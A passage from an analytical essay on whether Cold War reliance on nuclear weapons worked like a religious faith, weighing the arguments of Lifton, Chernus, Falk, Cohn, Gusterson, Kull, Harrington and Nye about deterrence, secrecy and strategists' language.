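Farrell also wrote that the people in the shelter felt they now had the means to end the war quickly and "save thousands of American lives". American forces were preparing to invade Japan. News of the test reached President Truman and Winston Churchill at the Potsdam conference and convinced them that an invasion would be unnecessary, according to Atomic Archive. Japan surrendered five days after the bombing of Nagasaki, and many soldiers who had expected to land on its beaches believed that the bomb had saved their lives.

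The soldiers' belief that the bomb spared them from having to invade Japan is a belief in deliverance, so it belongs under religious function. But gratitude for a rescue isn't necessarily religious. A patient can be grateful for penicillin without worshipping it. The soldiers' belief is also a claim about history, which historians can debate with evidence. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August, between the two bombings, so it is hard to say how much each event contributed to the surrender.

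The belief becomes more like a faith when people extend it from one past rescue to a promise of permanent protection. In 1945 only one country had the bomb. Even if the bomb saved every soldier in the invasion force, that would reveal little about whether it protects people once both sides have it. The story of rescue also leaves out the people who were bombed. On the night after the test, Farrell overheard airport employees in Albuquerque talking about the flash, and one said it must be terrible to have such bombs fall on a city.

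### Edward Teller as the leading example

The Trinity witnesses were reacting to a single morning, but Edward Teller spent much of his career on nuclear weapons. The New York Review of Books' *Edward Teller* describes him as a principal architect of the hydrogen bomb, the founder of the Livermore weapons laboratory, and a passionate advocate of nuclear power and antimissile defence. First Things reported that Lifton and Markusen saw him as the prototype of someone who identified the bomb with a quasi-religious salvation.

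Some of what others wrote about him supports this by describing large hopes of deliverance. The New York Sun's *The Politics of Annihilation*, a sympathetic review of a biography, says he believed that only new forms of power and energy could save the world, and that lasers and other technology could remove the threat of nuclear war forever.

Teller's words are harder to classify. In *The Legacy of Hiroshima*, Teller (1962) told readers that none of his statements could be proved and that some of his conclusions would be wrong. He then declared himself "fully convinced" that they were correct. His certainty went beyond his evidence, as critics often say of faith. But authors often stand by everything in a book while expecting it to contain mistakes, a puzzle philosophers call the preface paradox. Someone who considered his doctrine sacred would be unlikely to begin by predicting errors in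 it.

He had also been right against the experts before. He conceived of the hydrogen bomb in 1942, Oppenheimer called it impossible, and about ten years later it worked. That gave him a reason to discount the experts the next time, but not a very good one in the case of missile defence, because an enemy would look for ways to defeat a shield, and the hydrogen bomb had faced no such obstacle.

If missile defence had succeeded as Teller hoped, it would have made nuclear missiles useless. A worshipper of the bomb would be unlikely to want that, so Teller seems to have trusted in technology and American strength more than in any particular weapon. A published abstract of Lifton and Markusen's book, *The genocidal mentality*, lists several other motives for people in his profession, including a passion for solving problems and the feeling that whatever can be made must be made, but presents politics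 as probably the most important. Scientists raced to build the atomic bomb before Germany did and later feared that the Soviet Union would get the hydrogen bomb first. That fear could explain much of Teller's career without any hope of salvation. He is a plausible example of someone for whom the bomb served a religious function, but he is only one man, and Lifton and Markusen picked him because he was extreme.

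### The hero, the shield and the monster

In *Mythology and Nuclear Strategy*, the religion scholar Ira Chernus tried to explain how most Americans, who were neither physicists nor witnesses of a test, thought about nuclear war. He began by noting that few of them knew even the basic vocabulary, such as the difference between "counterforce" (aiming at enemy weapons) and "countervalue" (aiming at enemy cities). Lifton's concept of psychic numbing explained why they avoided the topic. Chernus argued that when they did face it, they turned it into myth.

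He thought the myth had changed with American strategy. For the first decade or so after 1945, Americans saw war as a battle of total good against total evil. In the version of the myth that he found almost everywhere, a heroic warrior takes up a magic weapon against a pitiless monster. The warrior may suffer or even die, but he will rise again and win, because he has both right and an invincible weapon on his side.

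This story became hard to sustain once the Soviet Union, the monster in it, had the same weapon. In the late 1950s and early 1960s the American government adopted deterrence, and the public came to see the magic weapon as a magic shield, a wall behind which they could wait for a lost paradise to return. The Soviets had a wall too, and each side felt safe only if its own was higher. Chernus used this to explain why the arms race sped up in the 1960s, even though a policy meant only to prevent war might have slowed it.

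Chernus added a third myth, about omnipotence. Some interpreters of American policy believed that the government privately used its arsenal to deter not only attacks on the United States but also Soviet moves in places such as Vietnam and the Middle East. If they were right, Chernus thought, the United States wanted to keep the Soviet monster penned in its lair while dominating events everywhere else. He linked this wish to the Christian and monarchical past of both superpowers, whose revolutions had rejected the old authorities but perhaps not the idea that one power should rule over all. *The rise and fall of nuclearism*, a later history, also traces faith in the bomb's omnipotence to religious and scientific trends in the West, and argues that politicians considered the bomb omnipotent immediately.

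Chernus's account differs from Lifton's on how people imagine nuclear war. A numb person has too few images of it and feels little about those he has, while a person caught up in a myth has plenty and finds them satisfying, even if he cannot say why. Chernus argues that the two states reinforce each other. Numb people lose touch with myth and accept only literal truth, so they take the story of hero and monster for a plain description of the world. The story is too thin to move them deeply, but it comforts them enough to keep them numb. In *Nuclear Madness*, Chernus later traced this condition to the start of the modern age, when the West mastered technology and lost its religious imagination.

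The remedies differ too. If numbness were the only problem, frightening pictures of the consequences might be enough to rouse people. Chernus wanted pictures more horrifying than any people had yet allowed themselves, but he thought nobody could bear them without a hopeful story. So he proposed a new myth in which the weapons are the monster and all of humanity is the hero, like Odysseus's crew or Gideon's three hundred men. In this myth, agreements to ban the weapons are the protective wall.

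His proposal shows a limit of his method, because if disarmament fits the pattern of hero and monster as neatly as the arms race did, the pattern can't show that either policy is mistaken. Chernus would probably accept this, since he thought that people cannot do without myths and need better ones. But he offered no surveys or interviews to show that the public thought in these terms, and he held that the myths appeal to people mostly unconsciously, which makes his claim hard to refute. A researcher could still test part of his idea by describing the same Soviet missiles to one group as the property of an evil empire and to another as the property of a cautious rival. If support for American weapons depended on how the Soviets were described and hardly at all on the number of missiles, Chernus would have some evidence. It would show that nuclear strategy satisfied a need for myth, which is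 a religious function, but not that anyone worshipped the weapons.

### Was the Strategic Defense Initiative an idol?

In March 1983, about a year before Chernus spoke, President Reagan promised Americans something very like a magic shield. He said that people must be capable of rising above threats to one another's existence, and he called on the scientists who had produced nuclear weapons to find a way to make them "impotent and obsolete". The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was meant to stop missiles in layers. Some defences would attack the rockets while their engines burned, others the warheads as they coasted through space, and a last layer whatever came down towards its targets.

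Layered defences are attractive because an attacker has to get through every layer. Suppose that each of three layers stopped 80 per cent of the warheads that reached it, and that the layers failed independently. Only 0.8 per cent of the warheads would get through, but in an attack with 5,000 warheads that would still mean 40 nuclear explosions. A fault common to all three layers could let in far more.

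Lifton concentrated on SDI's promise of total protection. He thought the central truth of the nuclear age was that everyone is vulnerable, and that SDI offered a "magical reversal" of it. He also thought the programme would make human beings "virtual bystanders". One technology would protect them against another, and nobody would feel responsible for making peace. He noted that SDI would rely on technology related to that of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose explosion in early 1986 had just shown Americans how the most advanced technology can fail.

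Lifton based his charge of idolatry on dictionary definitions of an idol as a physical object, usually man-made, that people worship as a god. The definitions also cover attachment that approaches the veneration due to divine power, and things "visible but without substance". He imagined the diagrams of SDI's layers as the nightmare of a theologian who feared that people were straying from their Creator. He considered this idolatry unprecedented in scope because the head of state had called the whole nation to it.

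His evidence doesn't include literal worship. He described people who found SDI comforting, persuasive or even inspiring while suspecting that it might be a fraud, and few worshippers feel that way about their god. The phrase "without substance" also presupposes that the shield wouldn't work. If engineers had built one that stopped every missile, relying on it would have been sensible, however fondly people felt about it. The accusation of idolatry therefore depends on the technical judgement that the shield would fail, and can't be used to support that judgement.

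SDI is a better example of a religious function. Reagan offered a moral purpose and deliverance from the worst danger people could imagine. Lifton also detected nostalgia for a time when Americans had felt nearly invulnerable. He repeated a suggestion that Reagan, an old man about to leave office, wanted to make his peace with God and history. This may be true, but it is a guess about Reagan's private motives, and Lifton offered no evidence for it from Reagan's papers or conversation.

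SDI's supporters had a moral answer as well as a military one. They could say that defending people is better than threatening to kill millions of them, and Lifton took this argument seriously. He thought supporters of the arms race had been "half-converted" to the peace movement's view that such threats are wrong, but remained as committed to the weapons as before.

The military answer was that a partial missile defence still has value. Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each of 1,000 missile silos, and any warhead that arrives destroys its silo. Without a defence, no missiles survive. A defence that stops half of the warheads at random would stop both warheads aimed at about one silo in four, leaving about 250 missiles for retaliation. The attacker can't know beforehand which missiles will survive, and may decide not to attack. The same defence would be nearly useless to civilians,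 since 1,000 of 2,000 warheads aimed at cities would still get through.

Lifton conceded that SDI could destroy some missiles, but he called the promise of total protection an illusion. The military argument for SDI does not rely on that promise. A partial defence strengthens deterrence by protecting the weapons that threaten retaliation, but it leaves the population as vulnerable as Lifton said. Some officials also set conditions that a true believer would not have accepted. In 1985 Paul Nitze, who advised Reagan on arms control, said that the United States should deploy such a system only if it could survive an attack and if adding to it cost less than the extra missiles needed to overcome it. Engineers could find out whether a design met those conditions, and supporters who accepted them were treating SDI as an ordinary military project.

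Lifton's more serious worry about SDI is strategic, and it would apply even if the government building the shield felt no reverence for it. If one country has a shield, its rival may fear that it plans to strike first and use the shield to block retaliation. The rival then has a reason to build more missiles, or even to strike before it is too late. A leaky shield could make this worse, because it would work badly against thousands of warheads but might work quite well against the few left after a surprise strike.

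### What would show more than a metaphor?

People describe many professions in religious terms without believing anything religious about them. Journalists call central bankers high priests, software companies employ "evangelists", and patients complain that surgeons play God. Insiders in the nuclear world who spoke of a "nuclear priesthood" may similarly have meant only a small group with secret knowledge and its own jargon.

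This objection shows that religious language is not evidence of belief, since Laurence's Creation and Lifton's idol can be vivid descriptions of attitudes that are not religious. It weakens the claim about function much less, because someone can depend on a weapon for meaning or deliverance without ever using a religious word.

To judge whether reliance on the bomb was religious, researchers would need to see how people behave when their interests and their supposed faith diverge. They could offer military planners a non-nuclear force that the planners agreed would deter an attack equally well at the same cost. Planners who wanted only security should be willing to accept the exchange. Those who refused and felt insulted by the offer would be treating nuclear weapons as something close to sacred. Researchers could also compare the planners with people who rely on a less revered technology,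 such as the engineers of a large dam, and see which group loses more confidence after learning of a similar fault.

Public statements would be poor evidence for such a study because deterrence depends on a believable threat, so a government has good reason to sound certain even when its officials have doubts. Private documents written soon after an alarming discovery would show more, as Groves's remark about the Pentagon does.

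The American public's reactions provide a rough test of whether its confidence in the bomb was faith, in the sense of trust that bad news cannot lower. *The rise and fall of nuclearism* describes panics after the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb and the Korean War began, after the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, and during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If Americans panicked when a rival caught up, their confidence had depended partly on being ahead and fell when the facts changed, so it was not faith in this sense.

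## What sustained the belief inside governments and weapons laboratories?

The American public lost confidence in the bomb when the Soviet Union seemed to catch up, but American governments went on building nuclear weapons and planning how to fight with them. Lifton looked for a psychological explanation, while Falk, who wrote the political half of *Indefensible Weapons*, looked at who controlled the weapons. If a few officials make nuclear policy in secret, they can continue it even when everyone else doubts it.

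### Falk on secrecy and the loss of democratic control

Falk thought the attitude behind nuclearism was older than the bomb. According to Connery, he called it Machiavellian, meaning a readiness to do anything necessary to win a war. Governments that already thought this way had little reason to hesitate when physicists offered them a bigger weapon. Sharp reports Falk's view that American leaders came to see their nuclear superiority as a practical asset and used it to get their way abroad. They also increased security and secrecy at home, which Falk believed undermined American democracy.

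To judge whether her country needs a new missile, a voter must know what the existing missiles can hit, how many the other side has, and what her own government plans to do in a crisis. Much of this is secret, so she has to take the word of officials, some of whom work for the departments that want the missile. If she objects, they can tell her that she would agree if she had seen what they have seen. Falk held that ordinary people had no part in making nuclear policy. When people worried about it, officials pointed to the Soviet threat, which he believed they deliberately exaggerated, and this made the weapons look like the lesser evil.

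In *Nuclear Weapons and the End of Democracy*, Falk argued that the mere existence of nuclear weapons damages democracy, because one leader or a small group of advisers can start a nuclear war without effective democratic control. A missile can cross from one superpower to the other in about half an hour, so a president who thinks missiles are coming has no time to consult a legislature. In a later interview, Falk added that many of the smaller nuclear states keep their arsenals and their plans for using them secret even from elected officials.

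This is a strong argument about power, but it does not involve faith. A government that hated its weapons and kept them only out of fear would leave the same few people in charge of them.

Falk (2019) also argued in *On Nuclear Weapons*, a collection of his writings, that voters cannot easily correct this because a bureaucracy controls national security policy. Americans may give their politicians a mandate to reduce the risk of nuclear war, but the mandate does not become policy. He thought most of the peace movement had failed to understand this and was campaigning for solutions that could achieve very little.

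Secrecy makes people give up on alternatives only if they also think the alternatives are unrealistic. Lifton found an example of experts telling them so in *Living with Nuclear Weapons* (1983), where a group of Harvard scholars wrote that living with the weapons "is our only hope" and called more drastic disarmament a "form of atomic escapism". The scholars may have been right, however. Someone who has examined a proposal can fairly conclude that it is unrealistic, so Falk's argument needs evidence that officials dismissed disarmament without examining it.

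Events in 1989 suggest that public opinion had more influence than Falk allowed. The first Bush administration wanted to replace the Lance, a short-range nuclear missile in West Germany, with one that had about four times the range. The New York Review of Books (1989) reports that German citizens and politicians opposed the plan, and that the dispute threatened to wreck a NATO summit. Bush then proposed cuts in conventional forces and agreed that talks on short-range missiles would begin before NATO modernised the Lance. The reviewer credited this partly to public pressure. But Bush also refused to consider removing all the short-range missiles, and NATO repeated that it needed nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air. Falk could therefore still say that the public had delayed the new missile without reducing dependence on nuclear weapons.

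Falk wanted people to see humanity as one community and thought the ultimate enemy was war itself. He doubted that fear of the bomb would be enough to persuade them. Connery found Falk's vision vague but worth pursuing, and thought Falk had grossly underestimated the Soviet threat. If Connery was right about the threat, officials who invoked it were giving the public a good reason for the weapons, not just trying to keep people quiet.

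### Is the culture the same in every nuclear state?

Falk wrote mainly about the United States, but the Indian political psychologist Ashis Nandy, in Himal's *Nuclearism, genocidal mentality and psychic numbing*, claimed that nuclear culture is the same "in Paris and Pokhran, Lahore and Los Alamos". Pokhran is India's test site. Nandy wrote that this culture, like Coca-Cola, does not permit local versions. He cited Robert Jungk's finding that secrecy, surveillance and police-state methods accompany the nuclear establishment in every country. Nandy thought that even people committed to democracy could take part in a subtle authoritarianism through the weapons.

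Governments with very different politics all keep nuclear secrets, which is consistent with Nandy's claim. But a dictatorship may be just as secretive about other things, such as its harvests. To show that nuclear weapons cause the secrecy, a researcher would have to compare a country's nuclear programme with its other military programmes, or compare the country before and after it got the bomb.

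Nuclear states have also differed in when they planned to use their weapons. Cohn (1987) points out in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* that the Soviet Union had promised not to use nuclear weapons first, whereas NATO planned to use them against a conventional attack in Europe. Such a promise may not hold in a war, but the difference suggests that nuclear culture can vary from place to place.

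Nandy's diagnosis of individuals is harder to accept. He called nuclearism an individual pathology and wrote that people in this culture usually have deep fears of impotence, which make them eager to take part. He cited Carol Cohn, who found a great deal of sexual imagery among American strategists. But Cohn warned against inferring the men's motives from the imagery, because it came from the wider culture. A fear shared by most people in nuclear establishments also would not explain why some wanted more weapons and others fewer.

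### Doubling and the "nuclear weapons self"

Lifton himself explained the insiders through doubling, in which a person forms a second, partly separate self to do work the ordinary self would find unbearable. He had developed the idea from his study of doctors in Nazi Germany. In his 1987 essay he used it to explain how strategists could keep building weapons although they knew what a nuclear war would do.

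In Lifton's account, a strategist forms a "nuclear weapons self" alongside his ordinary self. At home he may be a gentle father who can't bear to see a child with a burned hand, but at work he compares plans that would burn thousands of children. The second self is only part of him but functions as if it were all of him. It helps him fit in with his colleagues and protects him from the fear of death and, above all, from guilt. Through what Lifton called a "transfer of conscience", he keeps his conscience but applies it to the weapons work, where being conscientious means building reliable missiles and keeping his country safe.

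Groups make doubling easier. Lifton used the psychologist Irving Janis's term "groupthink" for assumptions that people must share and leave unexamined if they want their colleagues to take them seriously. Strategists who consider themselves practical may still assume that the Soviets are evil and the Americans good. Money, prestige and influence also make doubling easier, and Lifton thought the Strategic Defense Initiative helped strategists feel idealistic because they could say they were building a shield. He did not blame only the strategists, because he thought their attitudes were common throughout society and that they did its "dirty work".

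Doubling, unlike numbing, can explain how a man can feel deeply about his family and very little about the cities on his target list. But the comparison with Nazi doctors made the idea controversial. Lifton wrote that he was "not equating nuclear strategists (or anyone else) with Nazi doctors" and was only applying a psychological mechanism that can occur in many situations. Three years later, he and Markusen compared the two groups at book length in *The Genocidal Mentality*. Nandy, who admired the book, took from it that mass murderers in Nazi Germany and the ideologues of nuclearism showed "remarkable continuities". A reader could easily conclude that the two groups were equivalent, even though Lifton had denied equating them.

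Even as a comparison of mechanisms, the analogy between doctors and strategists is doubtful. Doctors in the death camps took part in killing people they could see, and had to return to it the next day. A strategist plans killings that he hopes will never happen, and he may believe that his plans prevent them. If he feels little guilt, that may be because he doesn't think he has done anything wrong, rather than because he has developed a second self.

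Surgeons, defence lawyers and many other people also behave differently at work and at home, so doubling has to mean more than this to explain anything. It would mean more if researchers found strategists who approved of something in the office and sincerely condemned it at home, but Lifton gives no such example in his essay.

### Carol Cohn learns the language

Cohn watched the process from inside and partly went through it herself. In the summer of 1984 she attended a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons with 47 other college teachers. Their lecturers were "defense intellectuals", civilians who move between government, universities and think tanks and work out the reasoning behind American nuclear policy. She then spent a year at the host university's centre for defence technology and arms control, where she went to lectures, talked with analysts, and interviewed graduate students at the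 beginning, middle and end of their training.

Cohn thought the work was fundamentally destructive, but she liked many of the men who did it and found them charming, funny and decent. In a shorter version of the article (Cohn, 1987), she rejected both insanity and evil as explanations and asked how "sane men of goodwill" could arrive at such results. She looked for the answer in their language, which she called technostrategic because its speakers took their way of thinking from technology and mathematical modelling.

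| Term | What it referred to |
|---|---|
| Collateral damage | Human deaths |
| Clean bomb | A nuclear weapon that produces less fallout for its power |
| Surgically clean strike | An attack on missiles or command centres, which by various government estimates would kill between 2 million and 50 million people |
| Damage limitation weapon | The MX missile, with ten warheads, each at least 25 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb |
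| Footprint | The pattern in which one missile's warheads land |
| Christmas tree farm | The part of a Trident submarine that holds its nuclear missiles |

Cohn expected to resist this language, but she enjoyed it. The words were quick and funny, and they made her feel like an insider. As she became fluent, her fear of nuclear war decreased, and she could talk about the weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn. She thought this happened because decoding the acronyms took up her attention and mastering the words made her feel she had mastered the weapons. The vocabulary also covered everything an attacker would need to discuss but had almost no terms for what the victims would go through.

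She also tried asking well-informed questions in plain English, and the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. When she switched to phrases such as "escalation dominance", they talked to her at length, but she could no longer say what she wanted to. The nearest term to "peace" was "strategic stability", which describes a balance between weapons, and anyone who said "peace" sounded like an activist. This is some of the best evidence for Falk's view that alternatives come to look unrealistic. Nobody at the centre had forbidden the subject of disarmament, but people who raised it in ordinary words lost their standing as experts.

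Cohn then concluded that changing the words would not be enough, because the strategists' theories were about weapons and not people. She was especially puzzled by a published argument based on the assumptions that both superpowers had only single-warhead missiles and that it took about two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo. If each side had 1,000 missiles, an attacker who fired them all would destroy 500 and have none left, while the victim would still have 500. According to the article, the aggressor would therefore be worse off than the country it had attacked. Missiles with ten warheads each reverse the result, because the attacker could destroy all 1,000 of the victim's missiles with 200 and keep 800.

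Cohn objected that the victim's country would have suffered something like a thousand nuclear explosions. An analyst could reply that he counts weapons because he wants neither side to gain by attacking, and that this protects people. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that a leader deciding whether to start a war would make the same calculation.

Cohn's findings support Lifton's view that people who worked with the weapons lost touch with what the weapons do, and that their colleagues helped this happen. But she explains it differently. The analysts she met were lively, joked constantly, and craned their necks to see a new B-1 bomber when their plane might pass near one, so they were not numb in any general way. Nor did they have to push away an unbearable truth. IGCC (2025) summarises her as arguing that the language let strategists put off facing the consequences of nuclear weapons,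 which makes it sound like a means of avoidance. IGCC is the University of California institute that held the conference where Cohn presented an early version of her work. Cohn herself wrote that learning the language was not a conscious decision to ignore human suffering and was "simply learning a new language".

A feminist critic of the arms race, who had no wish to depend on the bomb, stopped thinking about its victims within a few weeks. Strategists could have done the same without feeling terror, awe or a lost sense of immortality, so numbness among insiders is poor evidence of a religious attachment to the bomb.

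At the end of her article, Cohn suggested that the strategists' reasoning had little influence on what the government built and served mostly as an "ideological curtain", justifying decisions that officials had made for other reasons. If so, even a complete account of the strategists' thinking would not explain the arsenal, and the bureaucracy Falk described might be more important.

Cohn reports her impressions, and she doesn't count how often people used particular terms or compare strategists with people in other grim professions. Doctors and insurers also use abstract terms, such as "mortality rates" and "losses", and their work can save lives. The strategists' abstractions would be evidence of a special problem only if they led to worse decisions than plain words would. Her claim about lost fear is better supported than the rest, because other newcomers told her that they too had stopped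 noticing the language or being bothered by it.

### The weapons designers at Livermore

In the late 1980s, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied the people who built the weapons that Cohn's strategists wrote about. He lived in Livermore, the California town where Teller had founded a weapons laboratory, got to know its people, and interviewed the scientists about their work and beliefs. He also spent time with activists protesting against the laboratory. He published his findings in *Nuclear Rites* (1996).

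Gusterson found that the scientists included both conservatives and liberals, and that many went to church. Most had settled the moral question by accepting deterrence, believing that they were designing weapons so that nobody would use them. They learned to think this way gradually, through years of secret work that they couldn't discuss even with their families. Nuclear tests, which Gusterson compared to rituals, were especially important. A designer might spend years preparing a device, and when it exploded as he had predicted, he gained standing among his colleagues and a feeling that people could control these weapons.

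Gusterson's account partly supports Lifton. A test that makes something terrifying feel familiar and manageable does something that religious rituals also do. But Gusterson did not accept that the scientists were in denial. They had thought about their work and could defend it, and he thought the activists had learned their fear in much the same way as the scientists had learned their calm. It would be unfair to treat the fear as a natural reaction and the calm as a symptom.

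A successful test also gave the designers evidence that a particular device worked, because the test could have failed. If they made a mistake, it was to let that success reassure them about deterrence, which depends on how frightened leaders behave in a crisis and could not be established by a weapons test.

### What policymakers told Steven Kull

A persistent interviewer should be able to find out whether insiders were in denial. Steven Kull had practised as a psychotherapist for more than ten years when he began interviewing people who made or defended American nuclear policy. According to The New York Review of Books, he spoke to 81 men and 3 women known as pro-defence experts, including former secretaries of defence, former members of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, members of Congress, Pentagon officials, think-tank analysts, and six of the leading strategists of the 1950s and 1960s. He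 asked them to defend positions he thought made no sense, such as matching the Soviet Union in every kind of weapon and preparing to win a nuclear war, and he argued with them when their answers did not convince him.

Many of them agreed with him that Soviet leaders already had more than enough reason not to attack, and that a nuclear war would leave nothing worth winning. They wanted the additional weapons because of what other people might think. A former member of the Joint Chiefs was not worried about the military balance, because a nuclear exchange would be catastrophic for the Soviets whoever fired first. But he believed that leaders in poorer countries judged strength by counting missiles and submarines, so he thought the United States had to keep up.

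Another man, who did not believe either side could win a nuclear war, told Kull that the United States should look ready to win one because the Soviets were under the illusion that they could. Kull asked how he knew the Soviets weren't putting on the same act. The man laughed in surprise and admitted he didn't know. He added that if they were, both sides were wasting money.

These people stated the awful facts themselves when Kull pressed them, so they were not simply in denial. But *A Hearing for the Hawk* (1989), a Los Angeles Times review of Kull's book, quotes his finding that they alternated between recognising the facts and supporting policies that ignored them, "with little apparent awareness of the inconsistency". This is closer to doubling than anything Cohn described. Kirkus Reviews reports that Kull called it an inner conflict in which emotional needs outweighed concern for security.

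Not all the emotion in Kull's interviews was attachment to the bomb, however. One respondent said that military men dislike nuclear weapons because the weapons stop them from getting on their horses and charging the enemy. Kull called this group traditional because they treated nuclear weapons much like earlier ones and still thought in terms of winners and losers. If these men were attached to anything, it was an older idea of war. Someone who worshipped the bomb would surely think it unlike any other weapon, but they had either failed to see how different it was or had seen it and wished it weren't so.

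Kull's interviews also show how a belief about other people's beliefs can sustain itself. Officials who wanted money for a new weapon warned Congress that the United States was falling behind. The warnings worried European leaders, and officials could then cite that worry as a reason to buy the weapon. In the early 1980s, many experts feared a "window of vulnerability" during which Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American ones in their silos. The New York Review's reviewer points out that the fear ended because a presidential commission announced that there was no such window, not because the United States had built new missiles. If an announcement was enough, officials could have changed other people's perceptions without paying for new weapons.

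Kull chose people with hawkish views and argued with them, and some may have conceded a point just to be polite. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books already agreed with Kull about nuclear weapons, so his praise is not independent confirmation. The Los Angeles Times reviewer, who was more critical, thought that acting as though one could win might be a sensible way to deter an enemy, and that Kull had never answered this argument.

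### General Butler's change of mind

In 1996 General Lee Butler publicly made many of the same arguments as Lifton and called for the abolition of nuclear weapons. Before retiring in 1994, Butler had commanded the Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, and then its successor, the US Strategic Command. He described his younger self as one of the keepers of the faith in these weapons. He had come to think that the war plans he inherited were grotesquely excessive and that few civilian leaders had ever examined them closely. He also thought that deterrence had encouraged Americans to demonise the Soviets and had made them far too confident that they could predict how Soviet leaders would react.

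Butler is an excellent witness on some of this. He knew what the war plans contained and who had asked to see them, and his account of the secrecy supports Falk. He is less reliable on what his colleagues felt. People who change their minds often describe their old beliefs as a kind of blindness, but many of Butler's colleagues knew what he knew, continued to believe in deterrence, and had little reason to give speeches about it.

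His own history is also mixed evidence of faith. Relying on the weapons for decades in spite of what he knew would look like faith, but he changed his mind after studying the plans, so his confidence was not immune to evidence. The Soviet Union had also collapsed in the meantime. A strategist with no faith in the weapons could have supported a large arsenal in 1980 and seen much less need for one in 1996.

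Like Butler, several presidents were alarmed by what they learned. Fred Kaplan, a historian of American nuclear policy, says in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Trump’s nuclear insecurities and other secrets from the author of “The Bomb”* that several presidents had to consider using nuclear weapons in a crisis. Most of them studied the logic of nuclear war closely, and all of them then decided to "scramble out of this rabbit hole" as fast as they could. By Kaplan's account, some changed their minds while they were still in office.

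The case of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev fits Lifton's theory better. War on the Rocks' *The Human Face of Nuclear Deterrence* quotes him saying he could sleep again once he became convinced that "we could never possibly use these weapons", though he added that the Soviets must still be prepared. Khrushchev had evidently been frightened, and he lost his fear by adopting a belief he could not have proved. But he took comfort from the idea that the weapons were unusable, not from their power.

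### Do nuclear weapons work like money?

Kull's respondents doubted the military value of certain weapons but wanted them because they thought other people valued them. The political scientist Anne Harrington de Santana developed a similar idea in *Nuclear Weapons as the Currency of Power* (2009), which compares the way states treat military force with what Karl Marx called commodity fetishism. Marx thought people see the value of goods as a natural property of the goods, when it comes from relations between the people who make and exchange them. Money is the most developed form of this pattern, and Harrington argued that nuclear weapons hold the same place among the instruments of force.

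*Nuclear Weapons as a Currency of Power* (Harrington and Ford, 2012) is an online debate about the theory. Harrington agreed that a nuclear explosion is destructive whatever people believe, but argued that the weapons give states power only because people have confidence in certain shared practices. She compared the weapons to gold, since they are scarce and last a long time. Deterrence keeps them in storage, ready but unused, and treaties against their spread keep the number of owners small. States can then use their weapons, or the threat of building them, to obtain security, recognition or aid.

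A shopkeeper may know that a banknote is only paper, but she accepts it because she expects others to accept it from her. Harrington noted that people treat money as though it cost nothing to produce and would last forever, although they know that somebody has to do the work of maintaining it. In the same way, a defence minister can buy a new missile that he thinks is militarily pointless, because allies and rivals will judge his country by its missiles. On this theory, nobody in the government needs to have faith in the bomb, as long as each official expects the others to keep acting as if it gave their country power.

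This explains Kull's interviews better than Lifton's theory does, and it also explains why converts made so little difference. One general who stops believing in deterrence can't change the system any more than one shopkeeper who stops believing in money can. Scholars may also help sustain the practice. Harrington later argued in *Power, violence, and nuclear weapons* that the influential theorist Kenneth Waltz had presented the violence of nuclear weapons as a source of security, in a theory that only seemed apolitical.

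The comparison with money fails at an important point, though, because a warhead would still destroy a city if everyone stopped believing in deterrence, while a banknote would be worthless if everyone stopped accepting it. A government that fears an attack therefore has a reason to want nuclear weapons that does not depend on what others think of them. Money is a better model for the prestige and bargaining power that states get from nuclear weapons than for the fear of being bombed.

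Harrington also thought her theory made disarmament look more achievable. Christopher Ford, who had published her essay on his website, disagreed. He pointed out that a government cares about the power of its whole arsenal, not the value of each weapon. A country with a single warhead is worse off than a rival with thousands, and the rival might attack just to destroy that one. As weapons became scarcer, each would be worth more, so countries without any would have a stronger reason to build them. In a world with none, the first country to build a few would have a monopoly and might use them to stop others from catching up.

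Harrington replied that she wanted states not only to reduce their warheads but also to transfer their confidence from them to international inspection and control of nuclear materials, much as governments had moved from gold to paper money. But the governments that issued paper money could collect taxes in it and punish forgers, and no authority has comparable power over the nuclear states.

Harrington's theory makes it harder to tell whether the people who run nuclear policy have faith in the weapons. Lifton treated the continuing build-up as a sign that strategists were clinging to the weapons whatever the evidence. But if nuclear weapons work even partly like money, an official may lose all confidence in the arsenal after reading about a serious accident and still vote to renew it, because he expects every other nuclear-armed government to keep its own.

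## Was it faith, or a reasonable reliance on deterrence?

An official who renews an arsenal only because other governments keep theirs does not have to believe that the weapons make anyone safer. But many supporters of nuclear weapons did believe this and could give reasons. If their reasons were good, Lifton and Falk gave a psychological explanation for a sensible judgement.

### The case for relying on the weapons

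Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and no war between great powers has since come near the scale of 1939–45. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who had run the Carter administration's policy on the spread of nuclear weapons, defended a limited reliance on them in his 1986 book *Nuclear Ethics*. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, Nye (2023) credits deterrence with contributing to the longest period without war among the great powers in four hundred years.

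Nye compares nuclear weapons to a crystal ball. If the leaders who went to war in August 1914 could have seen 1918, with tens of millions dead and four empires destroyed, they might have stopped. Leaders of nuclear states can see roughly what a nuclear war would do. His best evidence is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. Harvard researchers interviewed participants twenty-five years later and learned that even the slightest prospect of nuclear war had deterred President Kennedy. He accepted a compromise and quietly removed American missiles from Turkey.

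Kenneth Waltz, whom Harrington criticised, was bolder, calling nuclear weapons "a tremendous force for peace" in *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*. He argued that a government planning a conventional war has to estimate how its army will do, which optimistic generals often get wrong, but a government thinking of attacking a nuclear state hardly needs an estimate, because it could win every battle and still lose its cities. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical article in The National Interest, quotes his view that "the probability of major war among states having nuclear weapons approaches zero". Arms Control Wonk (2009) reports that he even thought the gradual spread of nuclear weapons to more countries would be better than no spread.

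*The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* offers a more guarded version of this argument. Nuclear weapons can explain the superpowers' caution, since a government that grabbed too much would increase its own risk of total destruction. But a government may rationally start a war it expects to lose if it thinks peace would be worse. War could also start inadvertently, or because leaders lose control or act irrationally.

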